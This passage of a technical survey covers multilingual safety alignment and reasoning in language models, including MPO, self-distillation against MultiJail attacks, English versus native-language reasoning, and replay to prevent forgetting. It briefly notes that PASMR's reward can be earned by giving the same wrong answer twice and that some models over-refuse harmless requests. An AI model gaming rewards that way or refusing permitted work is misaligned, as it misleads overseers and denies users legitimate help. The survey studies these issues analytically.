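| MPO, English gap | 2.2 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| MPO, Arabic gap | 7.0 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| MPO, Swahili gap | 20.6 | 26.4 | 54.0 | 81.9 | 44.5 |
| MPO, Bengali gap | 35.6 | 51.8 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 58.2 |

DPO barely helped in Swahili, where MPO did far better. Average accuracy on a multilingual MMLU fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.1% in English and from 45.4% to 44.7% in the six target languages. The English MGSM score stayed at 88.0%, and the average in the other languages rose from 40.1% to 44.7%. Gemma-2-9B-it also kept its skill, but it was safer to begin with and its safety improved less. The average success rate of attacks on it fell from 11.0% to 6.8%.

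The constraint on English activity preserved skill in the other languages more than in English. Without it, scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of 10, fell from 5.26 to 4.41 in Japanese and from 4.11 to 3.46 in Bengali, but only from 7.25 to 7.19 in English. Removing the constraint also lowered average attack success slightly, to 4.9%, so the small gain in safety came at the expense of multilingual skill.

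Qin and colleagues later ran MPO on the older LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using the answer pairs from their DPO run, and got weaker results. Average attack success on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 11.8%, but it rose from 2.5% to 5.4% in English (from 8 successful attacks to 17) and from 14.0% to 22.2% in Bengali, one of the training languages. MPO preserved LLaMA-3's knowledge much better than DPO did, averaging 47.9% on MMMLU compared with 41.5%.

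### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output under more favourable conditions. Qin and colleagues' version gives two copies of the model different prompts. The student copy sees only a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher copy sees the Bengali request, the same request in English, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's:

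$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bn}}, x_{\text{en}}, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the output, $c$ is the instruction to reason in English, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In the "on-policy" version, the student generates the output $y$ and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, while in the "off-policy" version, the teacher generates $y$. Both versions update only the student's weights.

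The weight $w_t$ is large where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Before rescaling, it is

$$w_t = (1 - H_t)\,\big(1 - \pi_S(y_t^{*})\big)$$

where $H_t$ is the teacher's uncertainty over its 32 likeliest tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_t^{*}$ is its top choice. If $H_t$ is 0.1 and the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 20%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student already gives it 90%, the weight is 0.09. This helps to concentrate training on the tokens that decide whether the model refuses. The weighting lowered LLaMA-3's average attack success from 3.3% to 2.0%.

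The training requests came from XSafety, a multilingual safety dataset, and were the same as in the SFT and DPO runs. Qin and colleagues put the cost of writing answers at zero, compared with $650 for SFT and $1,200 for preference pairs, although professional translators had already translated the requests, which was expensive. The table shows scores before and after on-policy training. The MultiJail averages cover ten languages, six of which were not in the training data.

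| Model | MultiJail average | MultiJail English | MMMLU average | MGSM average | MGSM English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.3 → 5.9 | 7.3 → 1.6 | 58.3 → 58.8 | 63.9 → 63.9 | 90.0 → 92.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 → 10.0 | 13.7 → 1.0 | 64.7 → 66.8 | 64.9 → 74.0 | 51.6 → 84.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 22.0 → 2.5 | 1.0 → 0.3 | 32.1 → 32.0 | 11.0 → 11.6 | 25.6 → 26.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 21.2 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 0.6 | 48.2 → 48.2 | 56.0 → 58.1 | 78.8 → 78.0 |

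The LLaMA-2 average of 11.6 on MGSM is the mean of its 11 language scores, but Qin and colleagues print 12.8. Apart from this error, the results are the best evidence so far that a model can become safer in many languages without losing skill in English or other languages. Qwen3's large gain in maths is probably weak evidence of better reasoning. Its English score began more than 30 points below its Spanish score, and SFT on safety data raised it even further, so training may mainly have changed how the model presents its answers.

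How much knowledge the models kept depended heavily on the teacher's input. When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the reasoning instruction, LLaMA-3's average on MMMLU fell from 48.2% to 18.6%, and attack success was 11.6%. With the English request alone, its MMMLU average fell to 30.3%. Qwen3 kept its knowledge with every version of the input, so the risk varies by model. Letting the teacher's weights follow the student's also did harm. At the fastest rate tested, Qwen3's attack success rose to 35.5%, well above its starting point, and its MMMLU score fell to 58.5%.

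*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) also uses the model's English safety behaviour as a target, but calculates a change to selected weights directly instead of training the model.

### Copied mistakes and translation errors

All four designs can spread mistakes from English to other languages. If a model gets a fact about German tenancy law wrong in English and right in German, Yang and colleagues' method marks the wrong answer as better. For maths, they avoided this by keeping only problems that the model had solved correctly in English. Open-ended questions have no such check, so a developer would need a separate judge or a native speaker to remove doubtful pairs.

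Training on English answers can also spread English refusal habits to other languages. Apertus-8B-Instruct originally refused harmless requests about twice as often in English as on average across languages, so copying its English behaviour could make it less useful in other languages. Copying might help Gemma-3-27B, which over-refused less in English than in Arabic or Vietnamese. The safety tests used for the MPO and self-distillation results consist almost entirely of harmful requests, so they can't show whether over-refusal rose.

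Zhao and colleagues defend using English as the standard by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. That is reasonable for requests for bomb-making instructions, but less convincing for the local harms that Aakanksha and colleagues studied, because the model may not recognise those harms in English either.

Translation introduces errors. Zhao and colleagues repeated their training with data from three translation models of increasing size. MPO had the lowest attack success at every level of translation quality, while the rival methods were less stable. Errors in the requests themselves may be harder to tolerate. Qin and colleagues warn that poorly translated requests can harm self-distillation, since the teacher would then reason about a different question from the one the student sees.

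### How far English limits the other languages

A weak reference language produces a weak target. When MPO used the Bengali or Swahili gap, the model became less safe on average than it had been before training. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing the gap with fixed targets from 0.1 to 20. The larger ones improved safety but badly damaged general skill. A fixed target of 1.58, the average English gap, brought only limited gains, so the differences between individual requests seem to matter.

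Yang and colleagues' method has a similar limit. Its pairs are informative only while the model's English answers are better than its answers in other languages, so the method becomes less effective as those languages catch up. By the second round, the Spanish and German win rates had stopped rising. The English answers can still improve, which gives the other languages a higher standard to learn from, but Yang and colleagues expect the gains to run out.

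English is not always the best reference language. For Qwen2.5, which is strong in both English and Chinese, MPO worked better with the Chinese gap than with the English one. For Qwen3, self-distillation worked better from English, leaving average attack success at 10.0%, compared with 11.8% from Chinese. Developers can compare candidate languages on a small set of requests before choosing one.

### Languages the model barely knows

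English supervision works best when the model already has the skill but doesn't use it. Yang and colleagues repeated their method with Thai, Bengali and Swahili, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. After two rounds, Llama 3's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 2.8% to 28.1% in Thai, but only from 1.1% to 4.5% in Bengali and from 1.0% to 2.1% in Swahili. The Swahili gain is within the margin of error for two separate tests of 805 prompts.

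The model's own poor translations were only part of the problem. Even with Google Translate, the final win rates were only 6.0% in Bengali and 3.5% in Swahili. Yang and colleagues conclude that later training can't make up for the lack of pretraining text in these languages.

Training can make a model safer in a language without making it more skilled in that language, perhaps because a refusal takes only a few stock phrases. On-policy self-distillation cut the success rate of Swahili attacks on LLaMA-3 from 69.5% to 4.1%, while the model's Swahili maths score fell from 30.4% to 29.2%. But even a refusal requires some command of the language. Qwen3 reasoned safely in English about harmful Swahili requests but often failed to produce a valid Swahili reply.

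For such languages, a developer still needs text and answers from competent speakers. Dobler and colleagues' results suggest that native data would fix the problem, though the failures above don't prove it. Swahili scores rose far more after training on Swahili alone than after training on an equal mix of languages. Those scores came from machine-checked puzzles rather than open-ended answers, so native speakers should also read a sample of the finished model's replies.

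## Reasoning in English and answering in the user's language

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. A model given a question in Thai can reason in Thai or English and still answer in Thai. Most open reasoning models reason in English by default, much as PLUG's models wrote an English answer before the Thai one.

Models usually reason more accurately in English, which dominates their training text. The language seems to matter even when the content stays the same. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), translating reasoning traces from Swahili or Telugu into English usually led to better answers. But users who can't read English can't check reasoning written in it, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to have the model reason in the user's language.

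### One problem by two routes

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) give a maths problem about a farmer called Randy in *The Power of Question Alignment in Multilingual Reasoning*. Randy has 60 mango trees, and he has 5 fewer coconut trees than half the number of mango trees. How many trees does he have in total? A Spanish speaker might ask: "Randy tiene 60 árboles de mango. El número de cocoteros es 5 menos que la mitad del número de árboles de mango. ¿Cuántos árboles tiene en total?"

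| Step | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Spanish | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the question | Coconut trees: 5 less than half of 60 | Cocoteros: 5 menos que la mitad de 60 | The model misses "half" and gets 60 − 5 = 55 |
| Halve | Half of 60 is 30 | La mitad de 60 es 30 | Wrong arithmetic |
| Subtract | 30 − 5 = 25 | 30 − 5 = 25 | A skipped step, which leaves 30 |
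| Add | 60 + 25 = 85 | 60 + 25 = 85 | Wrong arithmetic |
| Reply | Randy tiene 85 árboles. | Randy tiene 85 árboles. | After English reasoning, a reply in English or a faulty translation |

Misreading the problem at the start can lead to a wrong answer whether the model reasons in English or Spanish. If the model misses "half", it gets a total of 115 even if all its later arithmetic is correct. Reasoning in English also requires a translation at the end, which is trivial for a number but harder for a long explanation. Reasoning in Spanish avoids that step, but the model has usually had less training in it.

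The practice material may also be faulty, because developers often make it by translating English solutions. In *Question Translation Training for Better Multilingual Reasoning*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) checked a maths dataset that ChatGPT had translated into nine languages. The translated solutions scored lower than the translated questions on an automatic measure of quality. The Chinese translation of one solution left out the step that added up a girl's money.

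### Learning to put questions into English

The method in that paper, QAlign, needs translated questions but no translated solutions. It belongs to the history of the field, since Zhu and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, but later methods build on the same idea. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns to translate maths questions from nine languages into English.
2. It learns to solve English questions, using English solutions.

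For a question $x_l$ in language $l$, its English version $x_{\text{en}}$ and an English solution $y_{\text{en}}$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log \pi_\theta(x_{\text{en}} \mid x_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{en}} \mid x_{\text{en}})$$

The finished model usually starts reasoning in English as soon as it gets the Swahili question, and it doesn't write out a translation. On MGSM, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 65.5% in English and 5.2% in Swahili with the second stage alone, and 68.0% and 40.4% with both stages. In their follow-up paper, Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 12.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, which reached 63.0%.

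The order of the stages matters a lot. When the team reversed them, accuracy fell below 3% in every language group, because the model tended to repeat the question in English instead of solving it. When they mixed both kinds of data in one stage, the model kept its 68.0% accuracy in English but averaged 3.7% in the other languages, where it often translated the question and stopped.

Zhu and colleagues also report that QAlign beat a model trained on translated solutions by 9.6 points. But QAlign's second stage used 395,000 English examples, while the other model had about 74,000 examples across ten languages. When the team used a much smaller English dataset, QAlign averaged 26.3% outside English, compared with 38.2% for their own model trained on translated solutions. QAlign's advantage therefore depends on having a large English dataset that would be expensive to translate.

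### Writing the English question into the reply

A more recent method combines an English question with reasoning in the user's language. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Align to the Pivot*, call it PASMR (Pivot-Aligned Self-Feedback Multilingual Reasoning). Given Randy's problem in Spanish, the model first writes the question in English and then solves it in Spanish. The first training stage is SFT on both parts together:

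$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(x_{\text{en}}, y_l \mid x_l)$$

where $y_l$ is the solution in the user's language. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model also solves its own English version of the question, and a program compares the two final answers. Matching answers earn a reward of 1, different answers earn 0.1, and a badly formatted reply earns 0. A small penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its first-stage behaviour.

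The reward doesn't use an answer key, so the model can earn it by giving the same wrong answer twice. For example, if the model misses "half" in its English version of Randy's problem and gets 115 both times, it earns the full reward. In practice, the two answers agreed far less often when the English one was wrong (12% to 35% of the time) than when it was right (82% to 98%).

The table gives average accuracy on MGSM in ten languages.

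| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 57.8 |
| SFT on solutions in each language | 41.6 | 59.0 |
| SFT with the English question added | 46.5 | 64.7 |
| The same SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 | 66.9 |

Writing the question in English seems to add about 5 or 6 points over ordinary multilingual SFT. The total gain for Mistral is much larger, but part of it probably comes from the training solutions, which a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote. Mistral's English score rose from 41.2% to 63.2%, which better translation can't explain.

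Llama 3 gained less on MSVAMP, a second set of maths problems. Its average rose from 69.5% to 71.3%, slightly below the 72.1% from translating each question into English, answering it and translating the answer back. Its Russian score fell from 73.1% to 71.0%. When the team used different problems for the reinforcement learning, the average reached 74.0%, so the choice of problems may explain some of the shortfall.

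### Judging other languages by the English reasoning

Another 2024 method, MAPO, keeps the reasoning in the user's language but prefers traces that resemble the English one. She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, had a model write several solutions to each problem in, say, Spanish, and one in English. A separate translation model then scored each Spanish solution $y$ by the probability of producing the English solution from it:

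$$s(y) = P_{\text{translation}}(y_{\text{en}} \mid y)$$

In each DPO pair, the Spanish solution with the higher score is the chosen answer. If the English solution to Randy's problem goes through 30, 25 and 85, a Spanish solution with the same steps should score higher than one that ends in 115. If the English solution is wrong, the method favours Spanish solutions that repeat the mistake. The team repeated the sampling and training for three rounds.

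MAPO raised the average scores of five models by 10.7 to 16.2 points on MSVAMP but only 2.1 to 9.3 points on MGSM. The preference data contained no English. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 52.0% to 45.6% in English on MGSM, although it improved in English on MSVAMP. The other four lost at most 0.8 points in English on MGSM. In the same study, SFT on the models' own correct solutions lowered the MGSM average of all five models by 2.6 to 12.9 points, even with a low learning rate and a single pass through the data.

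### Rewarding the user's language directly

Training only on English reasoning can make a model less likely to answer in the user's language. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) reports this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT on 1,000 difficult English maths problems. Its English accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.2% to 87.2%, but the share of MGSM replies in the language of the question fell from 99.0% to 31.0%. Joint accuracy, which counts a reply only if both the answer and the language are right, fell from 58.1% to 21.9%.

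The paper's remedy, M2A (Multi-Scale Multilingual Alignment), combines SFT with reinforcement learning on translated questions. It adds three rewards:

- **Context reward:** how closely the whole reply matches the meaning of a reference solution
- **Step reward:** how closely each sentence matches a sentence of the reference, with the order preserved
- **Language reward:** 1 if the reply is in the language of the question, and 0 if not

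A multilingual text model turns the reply $o$ and the reference $y$ into vectors $z_o$ and $z_y$, and the program measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. Copying the English reference would give a perfect match, so the method subtracts the similarity of shuffled versions, $\tilde z_o$ and $\tilde z_y$:

$$r_{\text{context}} = \max\big(\cos(z_o, z_y) - \cos(\tilde z_o, \tilde z_y) + 1,\; 0\big)$$

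The same shuffle applies to both texts, so an exact copy of the reference still matches perfectly afterwards. The copy scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for context and, by the same calculation, 1 for its steps. If the question is in Spanish, the copy scores 0 for language because it isn't in Spanish, so its total is 2. A Spanish solution with a similarity of 0.8 before shuffling and 0.6 after would score 0.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.2 for context. If its steps also scored 1.2, the 1 point for language would bring its total to 3.4.

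With all three rewards, GSM8K accuracy was 87.3% and joint accuracy on MGSM was 58.1%. Training improved the model's maths in English but neither improved nor worsened its reasoning in other languages. The language reward alone gave a joint accuracy of 53.8%, and adding the context reward raised it to 57.5%, so most of the benefit came from those two. SFT on translated solutions kept replies in the right language 99.7% of the time but reached a joint accuracy of only 45.0%.

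### What it costs to reason outside English

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models in 11 languages to measure how much performance models lose when they reason in the user's language without special training. The models often didn't reason in the language requested. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the largest DeepSeek model used the requested language only 46.3% of the time. It almost always thought in English when told to think in French, and mostly in Chinese when told to think in Japanese.

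The team then began each trace with a sentence in the requested language stating that the model would think in that language. This raised the figure to 97.9%. The table shows accuracy before and after the change. GPQA is a set of advanced science questions.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
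| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models grow. This is roughly true on the easier MGSM problems. On AIME, the larger Skywork model lost more points than the smaller one (15.2 versus 14.0) but a smaller proportion of its original score (34% versus 45%).

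These losses are partly due to a lack of training. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) compared the two kinds of reasoning after similar amounts of training. For each of five languages, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on about 10 billion tokens. The questions and answers were in the target language for both copies, but one copy was trained on reasoning traces in that language and the other on English traces. The averages below cover maths, science, general knowledge and programming.

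| Language | Average, own language | Average, English reasoning | Gap | AIME gap | Gain from English questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 5.5 |

Barua and colleagues had earlier found an AIME gap of about 17 points in French for the same base model, using far less training data. The gap here is 7.1 points, which suggests that more training closes much of it. Scores on difficult maths are still lower, especially in Swahili. On the easier MGSM problems, however, the model that reasoned in Swahili scored 93.2%, compared with 89.7% for the one that reasoned in English.

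The last column shows how much the models that reason in their own language improved when given the questions in English. They kept reasoning in Spanish, Swahili and so on, so the gain comes from the question alone. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in understanding the question, although translation errors in the tests could account for part of the gain. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) cites other studies that reach a similar conclusion, and the PASMR results also support it. Replacing Mistral's own English version of each question with the original English raised its average from 52.5% to 58.7%, and its average in Bengali, Thai and Swahili from 44.4% to 55.7%.

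A model that reasons in English still needs training questions in the user's language. Lasbordes and colleagues trained one copy of a model entirely in English and another on Swahili questions with English reasoning traces. The first averaged 38.0% on the Swahili tests, and the second averaged 70.5%.

Dobler and colleagues found similarly small gaps with reinforcement learning. In some runs, correct answers earned a bonus if the trace was in English, and in others if it was in the prompt's language. In the languages used for training, the English bonus gave an average advantage of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. These averages may understate the gap, because the team left out cases where the starting model almost never reasoned in the target language. For most of the post-trained Qwen3 models, only Chinese remained.

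When models rewarded for reasoning in a single language were given questions in a language they had not trained on, they reasoned in the training language 51% of the time and in the user's language only 35% of the time. For example, a model trained to reason in German might think in German before answering a Thai question. Training on all 11 languages together solved this problem.

Newer models still show the gap, but it may be smaller in the strongest ones. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, compares telling models to reason in English with telling them to reason in the language of the question. English gave equal or better accuracy throughout. The difference was largest in low-resource languages, and it was larger in science than in maths. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) was the least affected. The experiments with matched training used models of 8 billion parameters or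 fewer, so their figures may not apply to today's much larger models.

### What users lose when they can't read the reasoning

If the model gives Randy's total as 115, a Spanish speaker who reads "60 − 5 = 55 cocoteros" can see that it did not halve the number of mango trees. If the reasoning is in English, the same person may see only the wrong total. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) argues that English reasoning limits this kind of checking to people who know English.

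The developer could translate the trace for the user, but translation can introduce errors. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* tested this on GeoFact-X, a set of questions on the history, politics, geography and culture of five countries. Translating the output of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 8B into the language of the question lowered its answer accuracy from 26.3% to 7.9%. The same step raised the original Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 26.2% to 28.9%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but translation may have changed names so that they no longer matched the expected answers.

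English may also be a poor choice for questions that depend on local knowledge. On GeoFact-X, Qwen2.5 correctly answered 33.7% of questions asked in the language associated with the country, such as Thai for Thailand, but 24.3% of those asked in another of the five languages. A model may recall some facts more easily in the language in which it learned them. If so, reasoning in English about a Thai question could lose information, but the benchmark varied the language of the question and did not compare reasoning in English with reasoning in the local language. A developer should make that comparison on local questions before choosing English for everything.

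The effect of reasoning language on safety is also uncertain. The experiments above scored answers to maths, science, factual and programming questions, not refusals, and Lasbordes and colleagues warn that their models had no additional safety tuning. Qin and colleagues' self-distillation made models safer, but the teacher was given the harmful request in English and also reasoned in English, so the benefit may not have come from the reasoning language.

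A developer can test this by running the same harmful and harmless requests with each reasoning language. The trace and the final reply need separate scores, because a trace can contain dangerous detail even when the reply is a refusal.

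## Mixing pretraining text back in during alignment

During alignment, a model practises only what its training answers contain, however good those answers are. Replay mixes in material from earlier training, usually ordinary text in the languages the developer wants to keep. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay as the most widely used defence against forgetting.

### The replay loss

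During alignment, the model also trains on passages of text $z$ as it did in pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

The alignment loss can come from SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the replay. If the passages are in Thai, the earlier estimate of how a small training step changes the Thai loss gains a second term:

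$$\Delta L_{\text{Thai}} \approx -\eta\left(\nabla L_{\text{Thai}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{align}} + \lambda \lVert \nabla L_{\text{Thai}} \rVert^2\right)$$

The second term always lowers the Thai loss. It is small while the model still predicts Thai well and grows as the model forgets, so replay pulls the model back more strongly the further it has moved.

A developer can strengthen replay by using more text or by giving each passage more weight. If a fraction $\rho$ of the examples is replayed text, and each counts $w$ times as much as an alignment example, then the total weight of replay relative to alignment is $\lambda = \rho w/(1-\rho)$. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), which covers models that find personal information in text, used replayed text for 15% of the examples, with a weight of 0.01, so $\lambda$ was about 0.0018. That is weaker than replaying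 text in 1% of the examples at full weight, where $\lambda$ is about 0.0101.

Lowering the weight saves no computing time, because the model still processes every passage. In the same work, replay added 20–23% to training compute at a 5% share and 3.4% at a 1% share. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes that share and weight interact through gradient noise, so two mixes with the same $\lambda$ may train differently.

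### The pretraining term in InstructGPT

Replay has been part of alignment since InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, using a reward model. The training made the model worse at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French to English. The team then added a pretraining term to the quantity that training maximises:

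$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ has the same role as $\lambda$, and setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary PPO, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. The extra term greatly reduced the losses, and human labellers liked the answers as much as before.

This is good evidence that replay can work alongside preference training. It is weaker evidence about multilingual retention, because the prompts were mostly English and translating from French tests a model's ability to read French but not to write it.

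### Web text, old instructions and the model's own writing

Raw pretraining text gives the model practice in a language's grammar, vocabulary and facts, but not in answering requests. Replaying earlier instructions and answers gives it practice in both the language and answering requests, if the developer has that data. A developer who has neither kind of data can generate text with the checkpoint from before alignment.

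*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Nemotron 3 Super, whose original post-training data are public. Its developers replayed some of those data along with new text generated by the unmodified Nemotron. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining text greatly reduced forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models, and that text the model generated itself worked just as well.

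### A 5% share divided among ten languages

Suppose a developer trains on 100 million tokens, uses 5% of them for replay and divides that 5% equally among ten languages. Each batch holds 64 passages of 2,048 tokens.

| | Tokens | Passages | Average per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment data | 95,000,000 | 46,387 | 60.8 |
| Replay, all ten languages | 5,000,000 | 2,441 | 3.2 |
| Replay, each language | 500,000 | 244 | 0.32 |

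Each language gets 0.5% of the mix. With random sampling, about 27% of batches would contain Thai text, for example. If the replay were divided in proportion to the available text, a language that makes up 1% of that text would get only 24 passages, so an equal or tempered split is safer.

In the calculation above, replayed text replaces some of the alignment tokens. To keep all 100 million alignment tokens, the developer would instead add about 5.3 million tokens of pretraining text, which lengthens training by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, or 1.053.

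A 5% share is reasonable to try first, but the evidence for it comes from continued pretraining. *EvoLM* (2025) recommends a small replay budget, "e.g. 5%", for models that are then trained on specialised text. Judging by its model labels, the runs appear to mix 8 billion replayed tokens with 2 to 42 billion new ones. That is 5% of the original 160 billion pretraining tokens but at least 16% of the new mix, so developers should check which total a published percentage refers to.

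### Summaries in languages the task left out

When Vu and colleagues trained mT5 to summarise English guides, they also tried replacing 1% of the examples with unlabelled multilingual text in which the model filled in missing words. In preliminary runs with shares from 1% to 50%, 1% worked best. The table shows how closely the largest model's summaries matched the reference summaries.

| Weights trained | Replayed text | French | Vietnamese | Russian | Thai |
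|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 35.5 | 34.0 | 27.2 | 30.1 |
| All | The test language | 39.5 | 38.3 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| All | All 18 languages | 38.2 | 37.8 | 29.7 | 31.8 |
| Added prompt tokens only | None | 37.4 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 37.4 |
| Added prompt tokens only | The test language | 36.9 | 37.2 | 26.2 | 37.4 |
| Added prompt tokens only | All 18 languages | 37.2 | 37.3 | 30.0 | 38.2 |

When all the weights were trained, replay improved the summaries in all four languages, and the English score stayed at 46.7 when the replayed text was in the test language. But the model still drifted into English. A language-identification program's average confidence that the summaries meant to be in Thai were in Thai rose from 16.8% to only 32.4% with Thai text and 45.2% with text in all 18 languages.

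Replay helped less consistently when Vu and colleagues froze the main weights and trained only the added prompt tokens. French and Vietnamese summaries got slightly worse. In a smaller model, replay in the test language raised the Russian score from 14.3 to 16.1 and the Thai score from 17.3 to 20.9, but lowered the French score from 23.8 to 20.3. The English score fell from 29.8 to 23.5 when the replayed text was in another language. A short string of tokens can store very little, so even 1% replay may have displaced some of the information needed for summarising.

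Timing also mattered. When the team trained all the largest model's weights first on text in the test language and then on the English summaries, instead of mixing the two, the model scored 25.7 in French and 19.5 in Vietnamese, both far worse than with no extra text. The later English training could have overwritten what the model had learned from that text.

An earlier study, *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too* (Phang, Calixto and colleagues, 2020), trained the multilingual model XLM-R on nine English tasks, with and without replay from two million sentences in 40 languages. Replay didn't consistently improve the results, but it did help where English training had most lowered scores on XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another. Replay reduced the loss from 7.1 points to 3.3 after training on a common-sense task,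 and from 4.4 to 1.3 after a paraphrase task. XLM-R labels text and doesn't write it, so the study couldn't detect the drift into English that replay reduced in mT5.

### Replaying English during multilingual training

Aggarwal and colleagues used replay in the opposite direction, to protect English while a model learned from instructions in 11 other languages. They couldn't get the original training data for the instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models, so they had each model answer English versions of the new instructions before the second phase began. They then added a set of these answers equal to 5% or 10% of the multilingual dataset. For comparison, they tried adding the English dataset's own answers at 10%.

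The English and multilingual columns are averages over several tests. AlpacaEval is one of the English tests, in which a judge rates open-ended answers.

| Second phase | Mistral: English | Mistral: multilingual | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Llama 3: English | Llama 3: multilingual | Llama 3: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | 0.449 | 0.262 | 0.35 | 0.372 | 0.405 | 0.14 |
| No replay | 0.332 | 0.302 | 0.15 | 0.178 | 0.302 | 0.10 |
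| 5%, model's own answers | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.17 | 0.236 | 0.348 | 0.01 |
| 10%, model's own answers | 0.394 | 0.274 | 0.12 | 0.173 | 0.204 | 0.12 |
| 10%, dataset's answers | 0.404 | 0.276 | 0.08 | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.02 |

For Mistral, 5% replay recovered about half the loss in English and barely lowered performance in the other languages. For Llama 3, the best mix raised the multilingual average from 0.302 without replay to 0.359, but the model had scored 0.405 before the second phase. Comparing replay only with a run without it would miss that, by these averages, skipping the second phase would have been better.

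Raising the share of the model's own answers from 5% to 10% also reduced Llama 3's English MMLU score from 0.516 to 0.229, which is close to chance. Aggarwal and colleagues don't explain the drop. More replay should not have this effect by itself, so an unstable training run is a plausible cause.

When the replayed data used the dataset's answers, Mistral did slightly better on MMLU than it had at the start, but its score on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 0.35 to 0.08. This loss isn't visible in the averages. Replay apparently preserved the model's knowledge but not the quality of its writing.

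### MoE-CT and the fivefold replay

A model may need much more replay when it learns whole languages. In *MoE-CT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining two Qwen models on 20 billion tokens in ten languages. They found that ordinary training needed at least five times as much Chinese and English text to protect the models' original skills.

| Model and training | Chinese and English tokens | C-Eval | MMLU | Multilingual average |
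|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, before | – | 48.5 | 37.0 | 48.6 |
| ordinary training | 4 billion | 29.7 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| ordinary training | 100 billion | 39.5 | 31.3 | 50.2 |
| MoE-CT | 4 billion | 41.5 | 33.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen 7B, before | – | 57.4 | 42.7 | 54.4 |
| ordinary training | 4 billion | 50.1 | 39.2 | 58.9 |
| ordinary training | 100 billion | 53.3 | 41.1 | 57.6 |
| MoE-CT | 4 billion | 55.5 | 42.3 | 58.9 |

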